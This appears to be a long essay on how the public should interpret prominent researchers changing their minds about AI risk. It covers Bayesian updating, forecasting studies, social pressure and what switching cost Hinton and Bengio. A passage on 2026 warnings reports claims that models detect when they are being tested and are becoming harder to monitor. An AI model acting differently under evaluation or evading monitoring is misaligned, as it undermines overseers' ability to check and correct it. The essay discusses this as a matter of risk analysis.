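Chappell didn't expect this to matter much in practice, because the direct reasons for or against a theory will usually far outweigh the news that somebody has changed sides. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality who was warning about AI long before 2023, made a related point in his December 2007 blog post *Argument Screens Off Authority*. He describes a man named Arthur who hears two equally surprising claims about rocks, one from a famous geologist and one from a teenage delinquent. Neither speaker gives any reasons, and Arthur sensibly thinks the geologist's claim is 90% likely and the boy's 10%. In a second story, two people make surprising claims about physics and explain why. One gives detailed arguments with references, and the other makes several leaps of faith, so Arthur can judge the claims by the arguments, which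 are a better guide than reputation.

Screening off occurs when an expert's reasons are so fully known and understood that the expert's opinion adds little further evidence. The state of the world produces evidence, and the evidence produces the opinion, so someone who already has all the evidence learns little more from the opinion. Someone who knows only the opinion can still learn from the reasons, which could be better or worse than expected.

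In the example with unrelated causes, some readers can check for themselves whether there was evidence of the kind that moves experts. If they find it, their credence that the risk is high should be 53%, whether or not the expert had noticed it. If they find that the evidence wasn't there and the expert moved for some unrelated reason, their credence should fall slightly below where it began, to about 8%. A reader who can't examine the evidence can't tell which of these cases it is. Of the 230 experts in the table who changed their minds, only 38, about one in six, had such evidence. Averaging 53% and 8% in those proportions gives this reader a credence of 16%, the same figure as before.

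So a reader who can't assess the reasons still learns something, and 16% is the right credence for that reader. Chappell was writing for philosophers, who can weigh the arguments for a philosophical theory as well as Jane can. Few newspaper readers can do that for a claim about learning algorithms. For them, the expert's opinion is a poor substitute for the evidence, but it is the best they have until someone else checks it.

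Most readers fall between these extremes, because they can judge some steps of an argument and have to take others on trust. Hinton's argument about digital intelligence has steps of both kinds. Anyone can follow the point that identical copies of a program can pool what they learn, and Hinton's authority adds nothing to it. Few people are competent to judge his suggestion that backpropagation may be a better learning rule than the brain's, so his opinion matters there, as do those of the experts who disagree with him. His fame should count for little in his case that a capable system will seek control, because he makes that argument in plain language and an economist or a historian could test it as well as he can.

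Published reasons are often incomplete as well. Bengio's shorter timeline rested partly on his own research. In 2023 outsiders could know that he thought this research was promising, but not whether he was right, so most people could learn about that evidence only through his opinion. The same is true of what researchers learn from long hours of using the models, which they find hard to put into an argument.

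## First-hand experience of models: new evidence or salience

Using a powerful AI model for the first time can change a person's estimate of AI risk in two ways. They may learn something, as Hinton thought he did when a Google program explained a joke. Or a danger they already knew about may become more salient, and feel closer without being any more likely. Similarly, a driver who passes a bad crash usually slows down for the next few miles, although she has learned almost nothing about how dangerous the road is.

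One way to tell new evidence from salience is to ask what the person expected to see. In April 2023 Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had been thinking about AI risk for more than five years, noticed an almost pure case of salience in himself. Researchers had put 25 AI-controlled characters into a small simulated town, where the characters made acquaintances and organised a Valentine's Day party. When Carlsmith looked at a picture of the town, he felt more inclined to believe that he was living in a simulation himself. The picture made an old argument vivid but taught him almost nothing, because if asked a year earlier he would have said he was very likely to see such a thing, and a friend had predicted something similar to him months before.

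Few cases are this clear, because the researchers who became alarmed in 2023 were surprised and shaken in the same few months, often by the same program. Outsiders depend mainly on what those researchers have said since.

### Bengio's account of his own mind

Bengio gave the fullest account, in an essay of August 2023. He wrote it partly to correct a BBC headline of 31 May, which said he felt "lost" over his life's work. Bengio says he never told the BBC or anyone else that. He had said that the situation was emotionally challenging for someone who had built a career and an identity on being useful. He was troubled about whether his research goal, closing the gap between AI and human intelligence, still fitted his values. That question is separate from how likely a catastrophe is, but readers could hardly have known this from the headline.

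The essay describes several events, and they differ in how much he could have learned from them.

| Event | Did Bengio learn something new? | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Reading Russell's book in 2019 | Yes, an argument, which he understood but did not feel | Whether people can keep control |
| Using ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23 | Yes, he had expected such fluency decades later | The timeline |
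| Seeing GPT-4 reason better | Yes, he had argued that this needed new ingredients | The timeline |
| Reading more on AI safety in 2023 | Partly, since he had known the central argument for four years | Whether people can keep control |
| Thinking about his grandson | No | How much the outcome matters to him |

In 2019, Bengio understood Russell's argument but was, in his words, "somehow looking the other way". His long timeline gave him a reason to put the problem off, but no reason to think it would be easier when it came. If the argument deserves the weight he now gives it, he should have felt some of his 2023 alarm in 2019.

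Bengio's reaction to ChatGPT looks more like a response to new evidence than an effect of salience. He began by looking for its failures, which people swept away by a vivid demonstration don't usually do. He was unimpressed at first and changed his mind only after a month or two, and his concern kept growing through the spring. He was also testing the program against an opinion he had published, so its performance could contradict a specific claim.

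The grandson, then 20 months old, is the detail that most invites suspicion, because he has no bearing on whether AI escapes human control. Bengio's love for the child can reasonably affect how much he minds a given risk and what he would give up to reduce it, but it should not change how likely he thinks that risk is. Bengio makes a similar distinction with a story about the physicists Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi. In 1939 Fermi thought there was a 10% possibility of a nuclear chain reaction, and that the conservative thing was to play this down. Szilard thought the conservative thing was to assume that it would happen and take precautions. The two men could have agreed on the 10% and still behaved differently. Similarly, someone can become much more alarmed about AI without thinking the danger any more likely.

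The boy may still have indirectly affected Bengio's credence, by making him think about something he had been avoiding. Bengio says that people want to see themselves as good, so they brush aside the thought that their work might be destructive or look for reassuring arguments. On this account, his judgment was distorted before 2023, and strong feeling helped to correct it. That is plausible, but anyone who had changed their mind under the influence of feeling would believe the same. Bengio admits that cognitive biases probably still affect his thinking.

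### Hofstadter's distress and Hinton's lack of it

In a June 2023 podcast interview, Hofstadter called the collapse of his core beliefs "a very traumatic experience" and said he had not been so depressed for a very long time. His distress was partly a response to evidence, since GPT-4 seemed to refute his theory of how minds work. But the failure of a theory is a reason to be less certain, not necessarily a reason to believe the opposite. Hofstadter had lost his grounds for thinking that human-level AI was centuries away, but he had no new theory from which to predict that it would arrive in five years or twenty.

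Some of Hofstadter's other remarks are harder to trace to anything he observed. He said that the models had a million or a billion times more knowledge than he did, far beyond even Hinton's estimates. He also said that he felt extremely inferior, and that it almost seemed as if people were about to be eclipsed "and rightly so", because people forget things and contradict themselves. No performance by a program could show that people deserve to be eclipsed. His surprise deserves to be taken seriously, but these remarks are better read as a description of his mood.

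Hinton, by contrast, ended his Cambridge lecture in May 2023 by saying that he still couldn't take the danger seriously, emotionally. A few days later he told the New Statesman that he believed what he was saying only intellectually. Asked what stopped him from believing it emotionally, he said it was "too awful". The interviewer found him livelier and more amused than his message seemed to warrant.

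Bengio describes being in roughly this condition after reading Russell, except that Hinton had resigned from Google and was telling a packed hall that he had decided to shout fire. So a researcher can change his mind about a danger, and act on it, without feeling it much. That makes it harder to attribute Hinton's change to fright. Salience could still have played a part, because a striking example can seem more telling than it is without frightening anyone, and the joke may have been such an example.

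The same article quotes David Barber, who directs an AI centre at University College London, as saying that he had heard the arguments about runaway intelligence but got no "visceral sense" of them. His reason was that nobody gives these systems the agency they would need to carry out such threats. Only the reason is worth debating, since Hinton also lacked the visceral sense and came to the opposite conclusion.

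### Carlsmith's argument about predictable updating

For years Carlsmith accepted the case for worrying about AI while his gut still expected normal life, and he thought this might be evidence against the case. He later came to trust his gut less on this subject. Young men have gone cheerfully to war even though they would have agreed, if asked, that some of their friends would die there. A patient who is told she has six months to live already knew that she was mortal. In both cases feelings lag behind knowledge, and the lag is not evidence that the knowledge is wrong.

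From this he drew an argument about a pattern that was easy to see in the spring of 2023. A new model comes out, people try it, and many who were not worried about AI risk become much more worried. Their change of mind can make sense if they hadn't expected AI to improve so soon. But anyone who already expects smarter models, and expects to be more worried on seeing them, should be more worried now.

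The argument rests on a rule of probability. A person's credence today must equal the average of the credences they might hold later, each weighted by its probability.

credence today = (chance of future A × credence in A) + (chance of future B × credence in B)

Suppose somebody thinks there is an 80% chance that AI will be strikingly capable in five years. They would put AI risk at 20% if that happens and at 2.5% if it doesn't. Their credence today should then be 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.025 = 16.5%. If they say 5%, their beliefs are inconsistent. They could lower the 80%, expect to be less worried when capable AI arrives, or raise the 5%. If they keep both the 80% and the 5%, they can consistently expect to put the risk at no more than 6.25% when capable AI arrives.

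A bet shows what is wrong with saying 5%. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if the catastrophe happens, and assume the holder could collect. A person who says 5% should be glad to sell the ticket today for $6. But by their own account, there is an 80% chance that they will soon think it worth $20, and on average they expect to value it at $16.50, so they should expect to lose by selling.

People can follow the rule and still know which way they will probably move. The person in the example has an 80% chance of going up, from 16.5% to 20%, and a 20% chance of falling to 2.5%. Carlsmith borrows the example of a passenger on a river boat who thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, a sign after the first mile will say so. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill her, so her risk of death is 8% now, and she can be 80% sure that it will be 10% after a mile.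 Similarly, someone who thinks that advanced AI is likely and probably safe can expect to grow a little more worried as it approaches, but can't expect to jump to 50%.

In general, the chance that a credence will ever rise to N times its current value is at most 1/N. A person at 5% can have at most a 25% chance of ever reaching 20%. This applies to outsiders as well as researchers. Someone who put AI risk at 1% in 2019, and would have moved to 10% if the field's leading figures became alarmed, was committed to thinking there was at most a one in ten chance that they would. The same limit applies to anyone now waiting for some further sign before they worry, so it matters how likely they think the sign is.

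Carlsmith had broken the rule himself. In a 2021 report he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that people would by then have built the relevant kind of AI, advanced and able to act on its own plans, at 65%. Together these give a risk of under 8% if such AI is built. When he imagined facing a machine that could beat people at science, strategy and persuasion, he realised he would be much more frightened than that risk warranted, and he soon more than doubled his 5% estimate.

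Carlsmith considers the objection that a nervous flyer should not raise her estimate of a crash at home just because she knows it will seem far more likely once she is on the plane. Expecting to change one's mind is a reason to change it now only for people who trust their later judgement. Carlsmith mostly trusts his, because he will have seen more by then, though he calls this a judgement call. He applies the rule in the other direction too. If he meets a very capable AI and finds it less frightening than he had feared, he will count that as evidence that he worries too much now.

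Whether the researchers who became alarmed in 2023 had new evidence or were reacting to a more vivid sense of the risk depends on what they could learn from using the models. Bengio learned a good deal about what such systems could do by trying ChatGPT and then GPT-4, so his later judgement of the timeline deserves more trust than his earlier one. He could learn much less about whether people would be able to control the successors to these systems, and on that point his greater fear in 2023 is not obviously better informed than his calm in 2019.

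### How much of the surprise was real

Hinton partly concedes Carlsmith's point. "It shouldn't have been so much of a surprise," he told the New Statesman, because he had always thought AI would catch up with the brain. If that is right, he should have been more worried in 2015, and he already had grounds then for part of the fear he came to feel in 2023.

But there is a good case that most of the surprise was real. Bengio had not expected a program to pass the Turing test for decades, and very large jumps are consistent with the rule when the evidence that causes them was unlikely. Suppose that in 2019 a researcher gave a 10% chance to human-level AI within 20 years. She also thought there was a 5% chance that a program would master language by 2023, and that seeing this would raise her estimate to 80%. That possibility contributes 0.05 × 0.80, or 4 points, to her 10%. The other 6 points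 come from the 95% chance that no such program appears, in which case her estimate would fall to about 6.3%. These estimates are consistent, so she was right to go from 10% to 80% when the program appeared, and would not have been justified in doing so sooner.

The surprise may have come mostly from not paying attention to published trends. By 2020 others had measured how steadily language models improve as their makers add computing power and data, and Carlsmith knew people who had taken these measurements seriously and bet on them. Roger Grosse, the Toronto colleague whom Hinton emailed, told the New Statesman that AI systems were scaling in "extremely regular ways".

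The graphs were less clear at the time than they look now, and a researcher could reasonably still hold a long timeline in 2020. In 2018 OpenAI reported that the computing power used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. At that rate, a single run would cost about a trillion dollars by 2025, which nobody would pay, so some people concluded that the growth would soon have to stop and that a slump would follow. Later estimates put the doubling time nearer six to ten months, and developers also got more from extra computing power than the early measurements had implied, so the trend could continue for much longer than it had seemed.

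This evidence supports the change in timelines. It supports the fear of losing control much less, because Russell's argument was always about highly capable machines, and the arrival of a fluent model did not strengthen his reasoning.

The years since 2023 offer a rough check on whether vivid encounters with models were driving Hinton's estimate of the danger. If they were, his estimate should have risen with each startling new model. Models improved enormously between 2023 and 2026, but his view of the danger stayed about the same. That would fit either his having allowed for the improvement in advance or his having stopped revising his estimate.

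### What the size of a revision suggests

Psychologists and economists have found that good forecasters do not usually change their minds in a single dramatic conversion. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) analysed a forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015, in which participants gave more than 400,000 probabilities for almost 500 questions about world politics. It measured how often each person changed their forecasts, by how much, and how often they re-entered the old figure. In its hypothetical example, a forecaster gives Syria's president a 25% chance of losing office by a certain date, confirms it, raises it to 45% and then lowers it to 9%. Her two changes average 28 points, which is a lot.

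The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small changes. The least skilled tended to confirm their first judgement or to make rare, large revisions. People who revised often scored higher on open-mindedness, looked up more information and improved over time, while those who revised in small steps made better first forecasts. Atanasov and colleagues suggest that this is because a small revision signals confidence in the previous forecast. Training can also encourage the habit of frequent, small revisions, at least a little. In Scientific American, members of the team describe giving about half the participants, chosen at random, an hour's training in prediction. The trained group revised more often and in smaller steps than the others, and was more accurate.

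By this standard, Hinton and Bengio look like weaker forecasters on timelines, because each held one view for decades and then made one large revision. The comparison is a little unfair. The tournament measured people's habits over many questions, and each season lasted nine or ten months, so participants soon found out how they had done. Nobody was scoring Bengio on human-level AI. His public remarks are also years apart, so a series of small private changes would look like one big jump to anyone who read only those remarks. Hofstadter's jump looks smaller to people who know about the Chopin imitations and the meeting at Google.

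Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, found a way to test whether changes of belief are rational without knowing what the right belief was. They measure uncertainty as the credence multiplied by one minus the credence, which is highest at 50% and zero at certainty. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in credence. For a rational person, total movement must on average equal the reduction in uncertainty.

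For example, someone waiting to see whether two fair coins both land heads starts at 25%, so her uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.1875. Half the time, the first coin lands tails and she drops to zero, a movement of 0.25², or 0.0625. The other half of the time, she rises to 50% and then goes to either 100% or zero, a total movement of 0.25² + 0.5², or 0.3125. Her average movement is therefore 0.1875, equal to her initial uncertainty.

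Real people change their beliefs too much. Augenblick and Rabin studied more than three thousand people forecasting political events between 2011 and 2014, and found that their beliefs moved about 20% more than the reduction in uncertainty justified. Those who moved a lot on one question tended to do so on others. Overreacting to new information produces this pattern, and so does base-rate neglect, which means giving too little weight to what one believed before.

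A researcher who goes from 10% to 90% on human-level AI within 20 years has moved a great deal, 0.64 on this measure, but is exactly as uncertain as before, which is the pattern of excess movement. A rational person at 10% will reach 90% at most one time in nine. That is not very rare, so one such jump does not prove that the researcher was irrational. By the same method, a belief that began at 10% would need a total movement of about 1.8 before a statistician could reject, with 95% confidence, the hypothesis that the person was updating rationally. Still, an outsider who sees the jump should suspect that the researcher was too sure of the old view, is too sure of the new one, or both.

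The research gives more reason to doubt the researchers' old views than their new ones. People who revise their views a lot tend to have started from poor ones, and Hinton and Bengio now say this of their own earlier views. The known errors could bias the new views in either direction. Neglecting the base rate would make the new timelines too short. But *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in a controlled experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. One explained joke is weak evidence, but a program that can converse competently on almost any subject, decades earlier than expected, is strong evidence, and even a researcher who changed their view a lot because of it may not have changed it enough.

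People who have just found out that they were badly wrong should end up with a wide range of possibilities, because they could now be wrong in either direction. Hofstadter's refusal to commit himself to a date may therefore have been a better response to that discovery than Bengio's 90% confidence, though it sounds weaker.

### When the experience changes the judge

All of this assumes that the same person is judging before and after, with the same standards and better information. *The Paradox of Empathy*, by the philosopher L. A. Paul, discusses experiences that may violate this assumption. An experience is epistemically transformative if people can't know what it is like until they have had it, as with seeing red for the first time. It is personally transformative if it changes what they most deeply care about. Becoming a parent can be both. Paul is concerned with experiences that also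 change how a person weighs evidence, because their later approval of the change is then a product of it and can't serve as an independent check.

She retells the story of Ulysses and the Sirens to show the difficulty. In her version, nobody knows whether the song does any harm. People who have heard it say it showed them a profound truth, and people who haven't say the listeners' minds are damaged. Ulysses can't settle the matter by imagining the song, because imagining it accurately would amount to hearing it. He may reasonably refuse to listen, even though that looks closed-minded.

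An outsider might feel the same about researchers who come back from long sessions with GPT-4 saying that everything has changed. Their case is easier than that of Ulysses, however, because anybody can use the models. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, and plenty of people who know the technology well, LeCun among them, have used such systems and stayed calm. Using the models does not by itself produce alarm. Hinton and Bengio also came to them with a detailed expectation of what the programs would be unable to do.

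Paul also limits her problem to questions that no neutral test can settle, and timelines can be tested. Sceptics can measure what a model can do without sharing anyone's feelings about it, and forecasts can be checked once their dates pass. No such test exists for Bengio's doubt about whether his life's work fits his values, or for Hofstadter's sense that people may deserve to be eclipsed, so the only evidence on such questions is the listener's testimony.

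In *Religious Conversion, Transformative Experience, and Disagreement*, the philosopher Helen De Cruz argues that many conversions owe a good deal to irrelevant influences, meaning causes that have nothing to do with whether the new belief is true. But so do the beliefs that people convert from, which they often got from their parents. Unless the influences behind the new belief are worse than those behind the old one, they give no reason to go back. Bengio's alarm may owe something to concern for a young child in his family, but his earlier calm owed something to his enjoyment of his research and his wish to feel good about it. A critic who discounts his alarm because of such influences should discount his earlier calm too.

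De Cruz thinks converts have learned something other people haven't, that beliefs as firm as theirs can change. This ought to make them more open to people who disagree. Bengio draws much the same lesson, and asks people with strong positions on either side, himself included, to look at the feelings behind their certainty.

Her model of how a convert should argue is Augustine, the fourth-century theologian. He had talked his friend Honoratus into Manichaeism, a rival religion, and after becoming a Christian he had to explain why Honoratus should listen to him a second time. In his letter, he tries to show that the objections to Christianity that had once persuaded them both were weaker than they had thought, rather than offering his conversion as proof. Bengio's essay contains both personal testimony and arguments. A colleague who doubts him can set aside the grandson and the bad days, and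 check whether GPT-4 reasons as well as he says and whether anyone knows how to control its successors.

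## Social pressure, reputation and the cost of switching

A researcher can start warning about AI without having changed their mind about it. They may have worried for years but kept quiet because colleagues would have laughed or an employer would have objected. When they finally speak, they appear to have changed their mind. Conversely, once warnings bring attention and praise, people who are mildly worried may talk as if they were terrified. Anyone who mistakes either change in speech for a change in belief will wrongly conclude that new evidence persuaded an expert.

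### Private opinions and public ones

The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for hiding one's real opinion under social pressure. He used it to explain why the fall of eastern Europe's communist governments in 1989 surprised nearly everyone. Many people had disliked those governments for decades, but each saw only the others obeying. In Kuran's model, a person has a private opinion, a public one, and a threshold, which is the share of people who must speak out before that person will.

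A small change in one researcher's willingness to speak publicly can lead many others to speak. Suppose ten researchers all privately fear AI. One will say so whatever the others do. Two will join once 20% of the group is speaking, and the other seven need 30%, 40%, 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 100%. One speaker is only 10% of the group, so nobody joins, and the field looks unconcerned. Then one of the two who needed 20% retires, has less to fear from speaking out, and now needs only 10%. That person speaks, which brings the total to 20%, so the other one speaks, and so on until nine of the ten are warning the public, though nobody's opinion of AI has changed.

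Woodard calls such a chain a preference cascade. She suggests that the recent surge of open opposition to diversity programmes in the United States came partly from people who had always disliked them. She contrasts this with public support for same-sex marriage, where she thinks many people really did change their minds. Hidden views can also surface alongside real changes of mind, since a person who hears others voice a taboo opinion may reconsider the question for the first time.

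Anonymous surveys help to separate what researchers believe from what they will say in front of colleagues. In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers how likely it was that advanced AI would turn out extremely badly, for example by causing human extinction. The median answer was 5%, and it was 5% again in 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. So a good part of the field would admit to some worry in private, though an answer on a questionnaire isn't necessarily a settled fear. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its organisers wrote that people found such concerns hard to voice and that they wanted to make it easier. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed, including Hinton and Bengio, much as Kuran's model would predict.

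### How much of 2023 was a release

Hinton held back only briefly, emailing Roger Grosse about the danger in February 2023 and going public at the start of May. The day the news broke, he wrote on Twitter that he had left Google so he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company, which he said had acted very responsibly. He also gave MIT Technology Review less dramatic reasons. He was 75 and felt too old for technical work that required remembering a lot of detail, and he thought his praise of Google would be more believable after he left.

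Hinton's job restricted what he felt able to say, and other people who still work for AI companies are presumably under similar restrictions. But the restriction explains only about three months of his silence. He had told *The New Yorker* in 2015 that he doubted people could control smarter machines, and he did believe then that such machines were a long way off. Bengio, a university professor, had no such employer. He says he avoided thinking about catastrophe before 2023, which is different from thinking about it and keeping quiet.

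Hofstadter's case looks most like the release of a view he already held, because nine years passed between his outburst to the Google engineers and his own podcast interview. Melanie Mitchell, who was in the room, described the outburst to the physicist Sean Carroll in the podcast episode *Melanie Mitchell on Artificial Intelligence and the Challenge of Common Sense*. The engineers had invited Hofstadter, a hero of theirs, to help them think about how to advance AI, and they sat with their mouths open while he told them how much he hated and feared it. His terror surprised even Mitchell, his former student.

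Carroll asked whether Hofstadter would have been less horrified if reproducing Chopin had turned out to be possible but very hard. Mitchell was reluctant to speak for him, but her impression was that the harder it was, the better. A fear that it would be easy fits quite well with his dismissive articles, because a person can think that today's programs are shallow and still dread that shallow programs will one day write great music.

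Hofstadter was probably not misrepresenting his views, because Mitchell's 2019 book had already described his fears. Only his belief that machines would soon overtake people was newer. An outsider who mistakes the older fears for a reaction to GPT-4 will give them somewhat too much weight.

### Warnings in 2026

By September 2026 a researcher who warned about AI could become famous in a day. On 8 September Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He was 27, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, and had spent three years working at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Two current Anthropic employees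 and Senator Bernie Sanders publicly agreed with him, and Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development.

Coxon's resignation is weak evidence of a change of mind about AI risk. In an interview with Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, he described reaching a breaking point as models became harder to monitor and the pressure to win grew. He called models that detect when they are being tested a daily fact of the work. But he did not say he had once thought AI was safe. As far as anyone can tell, what changed was his willingness to take part.

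His motives are easier to examine. He left Anthropic after only four months, and employees must stay for six before their shares vest. He told Mills that he had nothing to gain from pushing up Anthropic's valuation. Mills contrasts him with researchers who left Google over safety after years there, presumably with their shares secure. He still owns shares in OpenAI, and a belief that AI will soon be all-powerful might raise their price. But The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* quotes him as saying that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, which would hurt those shares.

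He also got an enormous amount of attention, including from a senator, and attention is a reward. But he could hardly have counted on it when he resigned, since most people who post about leaving a job don't get that response. He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, and that he was worried about what the pressure would lead to. Someone who mainly wanted an audience would have had good reason to leave that out.

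Coxon said that many executives and senior researchers at AI companies soften their words in the press "to sound sensible" and express fear in private. Sceptics have long suspected the opposite, that the companies exaggerate the danger to make their products seem powerful. If Coxon is right, preference falsification continued in 2026 at the top of the companies that talk about the danger most. This is one man's report of other people's conversations. But Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, then said publicly that he put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, and that the company had no plan yet for keeping superintelligence under control.

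Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that some people thought Hubinger's statement was a blunder, while others thought Anthropic was marketing fear a few weeks before a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion. Observers disagreed about whether the statement helped or harmed his employer, so they could not use his incentives to judge his sincerity.

For the public, the main effect of all this attention is that each new warning is weaker evidence. In the earlier example of the alarmed expert, unrelated causes produced alarm 20% of the time. If the prospect of fame doubles that to 40%, a warning should raise an outsider's credence from 10% to only about 12%, instead of 16%. Some of the people warning in 2026 will be as sincere and well informed as Hinton was, but it is harder to tell which ones.

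### Converts who paid for it

Coxon's remark about his shares appeals to an old idea, that people are more believable when speaking harms their own interests. In the eighteenth century, the bishop Joseph Butler argued that Christ's miracles were more credible because so many supposed witnesses had converted despite the hardship it brought them. The philosopher George Berkeley used a similar argument in his dialogue *Alciphron* (1732), in which the character Crito asks of people who overcame their prejudices against Christianity, "is not their testimony so much the stronger?"

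Crito is answering a sceptic who wants testimony from Jews and pagans who never converted. The demand is unreasonable, because those who found the evidence convincing would have become Christians. Critics of AI warnings sometimes make a similar demand, for an expert who thinks the danger is grave but isn't one of the alarmed. The closest they can get is an expert who used not to be alarmed. Butler's argument has a more obvious flaw, which is that people have suffered for religions that contradict one another. Their suffering can show that they were sincere but not that they were right.

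The philosopher Joshua DiPaolo focuses more on what converts wanted to believe than on what they lost. He describes a reluctant convert as someone who did not want to adopt the new view and therefore searched hard for reasons against it. The novelist C. S. Lewis came to believe in God this way. The lawyer Michelle Alexander at first thought it crazy to compare mass imprisonment in the United States to racial segregation, then wrote the best-known book defending the comparison. DiPaolo thinks reluctance helps because it protects people from believing too easily, whereas eager truth-seekers may stop looking once they think they have found the truth. He doesn't think it is valuable in itself, since an impartial person who searched equally hard would do just as well.

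All three researchers who spoke out in 2023 were reluctant. Bengio first looked for ChatGPT's failures, Hinton found the conclusion too awful to believe emotionally, and Hofstadter hated it. None had an obvious wish for AI to be dangerous. Their reluctance should make outsiders more confident that they looked for reasons to reject the conclusion before accepting it.

It matters whether converts keep examining the question after they change their minds. DiPaolo has also written about converts who become closed-minded, and Woodard cites him when she warns that a change of mind can leave someone more intolerant than before. Converts are especially prone to this because they can say of any objection that they used to make it themselves. If they did, they probably understood the objection as it stood, but that doesn't justify ignoring a better version of it. Hinton and Bengio both say that they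 may be wrong, which is encouraging, but it would be a better sign if a new argument or result made either of them noticeably less worried.

### Cost as a sign of caring about the truth

The philosopher Matthew Shields, in *On the value of changing your mind* (2025), gives the fullest modern defence of the idea that it matters what a person loses by changing their mind. He starts by noting that it is hard to tell whether someone cares about the truth or only acts as if they do. A public relations expert defending a company presents arguments and evidence just as an honest researcher would. People can also deceive themselves about this, for instance by weighing evidence carefully only when it threatens their own side.

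Even a perfect record of being right would not show that someone cares about the truth. Shields imagines a know-it-all who is right about everything and has the best reasons for every belief, but who only wants the satisfaction of being right and would choose error if it became more satisfying. Similarly, Kant's shopkeeper charges fair prices because honesty is good for business, so his customers could find out whether he is honest only if honesty started to lose him money.

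Shields concludes that the best sign of caring about the truth is a change of mind that responds to evidence and probably leaves the person worse off. The loss may be material, such as income; social, such as friends; or personal, such as pride. It does not count if a larger benefit outweighs it, as when someone is briefly embarrassed and then makes a fortune. Shields ranks such a change above sticking bravely to an unpopular view, because a dissenter may enjoy being a rebel, while people who admit they were wrong lose even the pleasure of having been right.

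Shields's account has two weaknesses as a guide for outsiders. First, he is describing people who respond to good evidence, but someone who can't judge the evidence can check only what the person gave up by switching. That sacrifice reveals the person's motive, not whether the new belief is true, since Shields allows that a person may sincerely move from a true belief to a false one. Second, he gives too little weight to the pleasures of switching. Converts can enjoy having seen what their old colleagues still miss. Admiration also reduces the sacrifice, and his own article opens with examples of people being praised for changing their minds, including a journalist's suggestion that a biologist who retracted his own flawed paper deserved a prize.

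Woodard also gives more weight to changes of mind that require sacrifice, but warns that sacrifice alone is an unreliable sign. People who join cults often give up their money and their families. This looks like a terrible loss to outsiders, but the new members may feel that belonging to the group more than makes up for it.

A penalty for speaking out strengthens a warning only if it deters people with bad reasons more than people with good ones. Suppose, in the earlier example, that speaking out is so unpleasant that only half of the experts who become alarmed say so, whatever alarmed them. An outsider's credence after a warning is still about 16%, because warnings are rarer but no more accurate. If the unpleasantness instead deters only people with unrelated motives, the credence rises. Having to give up shares probably deters people who are chasing money, but it does much less to deter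 someone who is frightened, or who has spent a year among frightened friends.

### Advice that goes against the adviser's bias

In *The Value of Biased Information* (1985), the political scientist Randall Calvert modeled a leader who must choose between two options and can't study the evidence personally. An adviser sees the evidence but passes on only a simple recommendation. Calvert showed that a biased adviser can be more useful than a neutral one.

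In an example with invented numbers, evidence about AI comes in four grades, from strongly alarming to strongly reassuring. If the risk is high, the grades have probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, in that order. If it is low, the probabilities are 4%, 16%, 30% and 50%. The three advisers in the table see the same evidence but have different thresholds for issuing a warning. The outsider starts with a 10% probability that the risk is high.

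| Adviser | Warns if the evidence is | Credence after a warning | Credence if there is no warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant | Strongly alarming | 53% | 6% |
| Neutral | Strongly or mildly alarming | 28% | 4% |
| Eager | Anything except strongly reassuring | 17% | 2% |

Suppose the outsider would support a halt to AI development only if their credence were above 40%. The neutral adviser is then useless, because neither answer could change the decision, but a warning from the reluctant adviser could change it. Reassurance from a reluctant adviser means little, as does alarm from an eager one.

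An outsider who knows which way an expert leaned can use this to interpret the expert's statements. In early 2023 Hinton was a founder of the field who worked at Google and had strong reasons to think well of the field, so he was close to the reluctant adviser. He has now been warning people for more than three years, which puts him closer to the eager one. His first warning therefore deserves more weight than his later ones, and if he announced that the danger had passed, that would be very strong evidence. The same applies to Hubinger, whose job is to work on the danger.

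Canice Prendergast and Lars Stole's 1996 article *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* explains why established people are often slow to revise their views. It models a manager who makes a series of decisions and wants to look like a fast learner. Early on, capable managers trust their own information and depart boldly from what everyone assumed. Less capable managers do the same to look capable, so newcomers exaggerate what they have learned. Later the incentive reverses. A capable manager's early judgement was good and needs little correction, so a big revision suggests that the early judgement was poor. Experienced managers therefore respond too little to new information, even when they know they should respond more.

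On this account, an established scientist who moves a timeline forward by decades is doing what concern for reputation would discourage. Either the evidence was strong enough to overcome that concern, or the scientist no longer had it. A newcomer like Coxon, who was 27 and in his fourth month at a company, is instead tempted to overreact. That is a reason for some caution about his case, although researchers who want to impress employers don't usually resign.

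### What switching cost Hinton and Bengio

Hinton gave up less by changing his mind than it seems. He lost his salary, but he was 75, wanted to stop detailed technical work anyway, and had sold a start-up to Google ten years before. Nobody was going to take away his Turing Award. He didn't disown neural networks either. His warning even implies that they work better than he had thought, so unlike most retractions, it makes the work he is worried about seem more important. The change was hard mainly because he had to accept that his life's work might do terrible harm.

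His statement still has some value. Retirement removed most of what he could lose or gain, including the reputational motive that Prendergast and Stole describe. That makes him a reasonable witness, though a less dramatic one than the newspapers suggested. The best evidence of his sincerity is the email to Grosse, a colleague, which he wrote before the public attention and the invitations to address senators.

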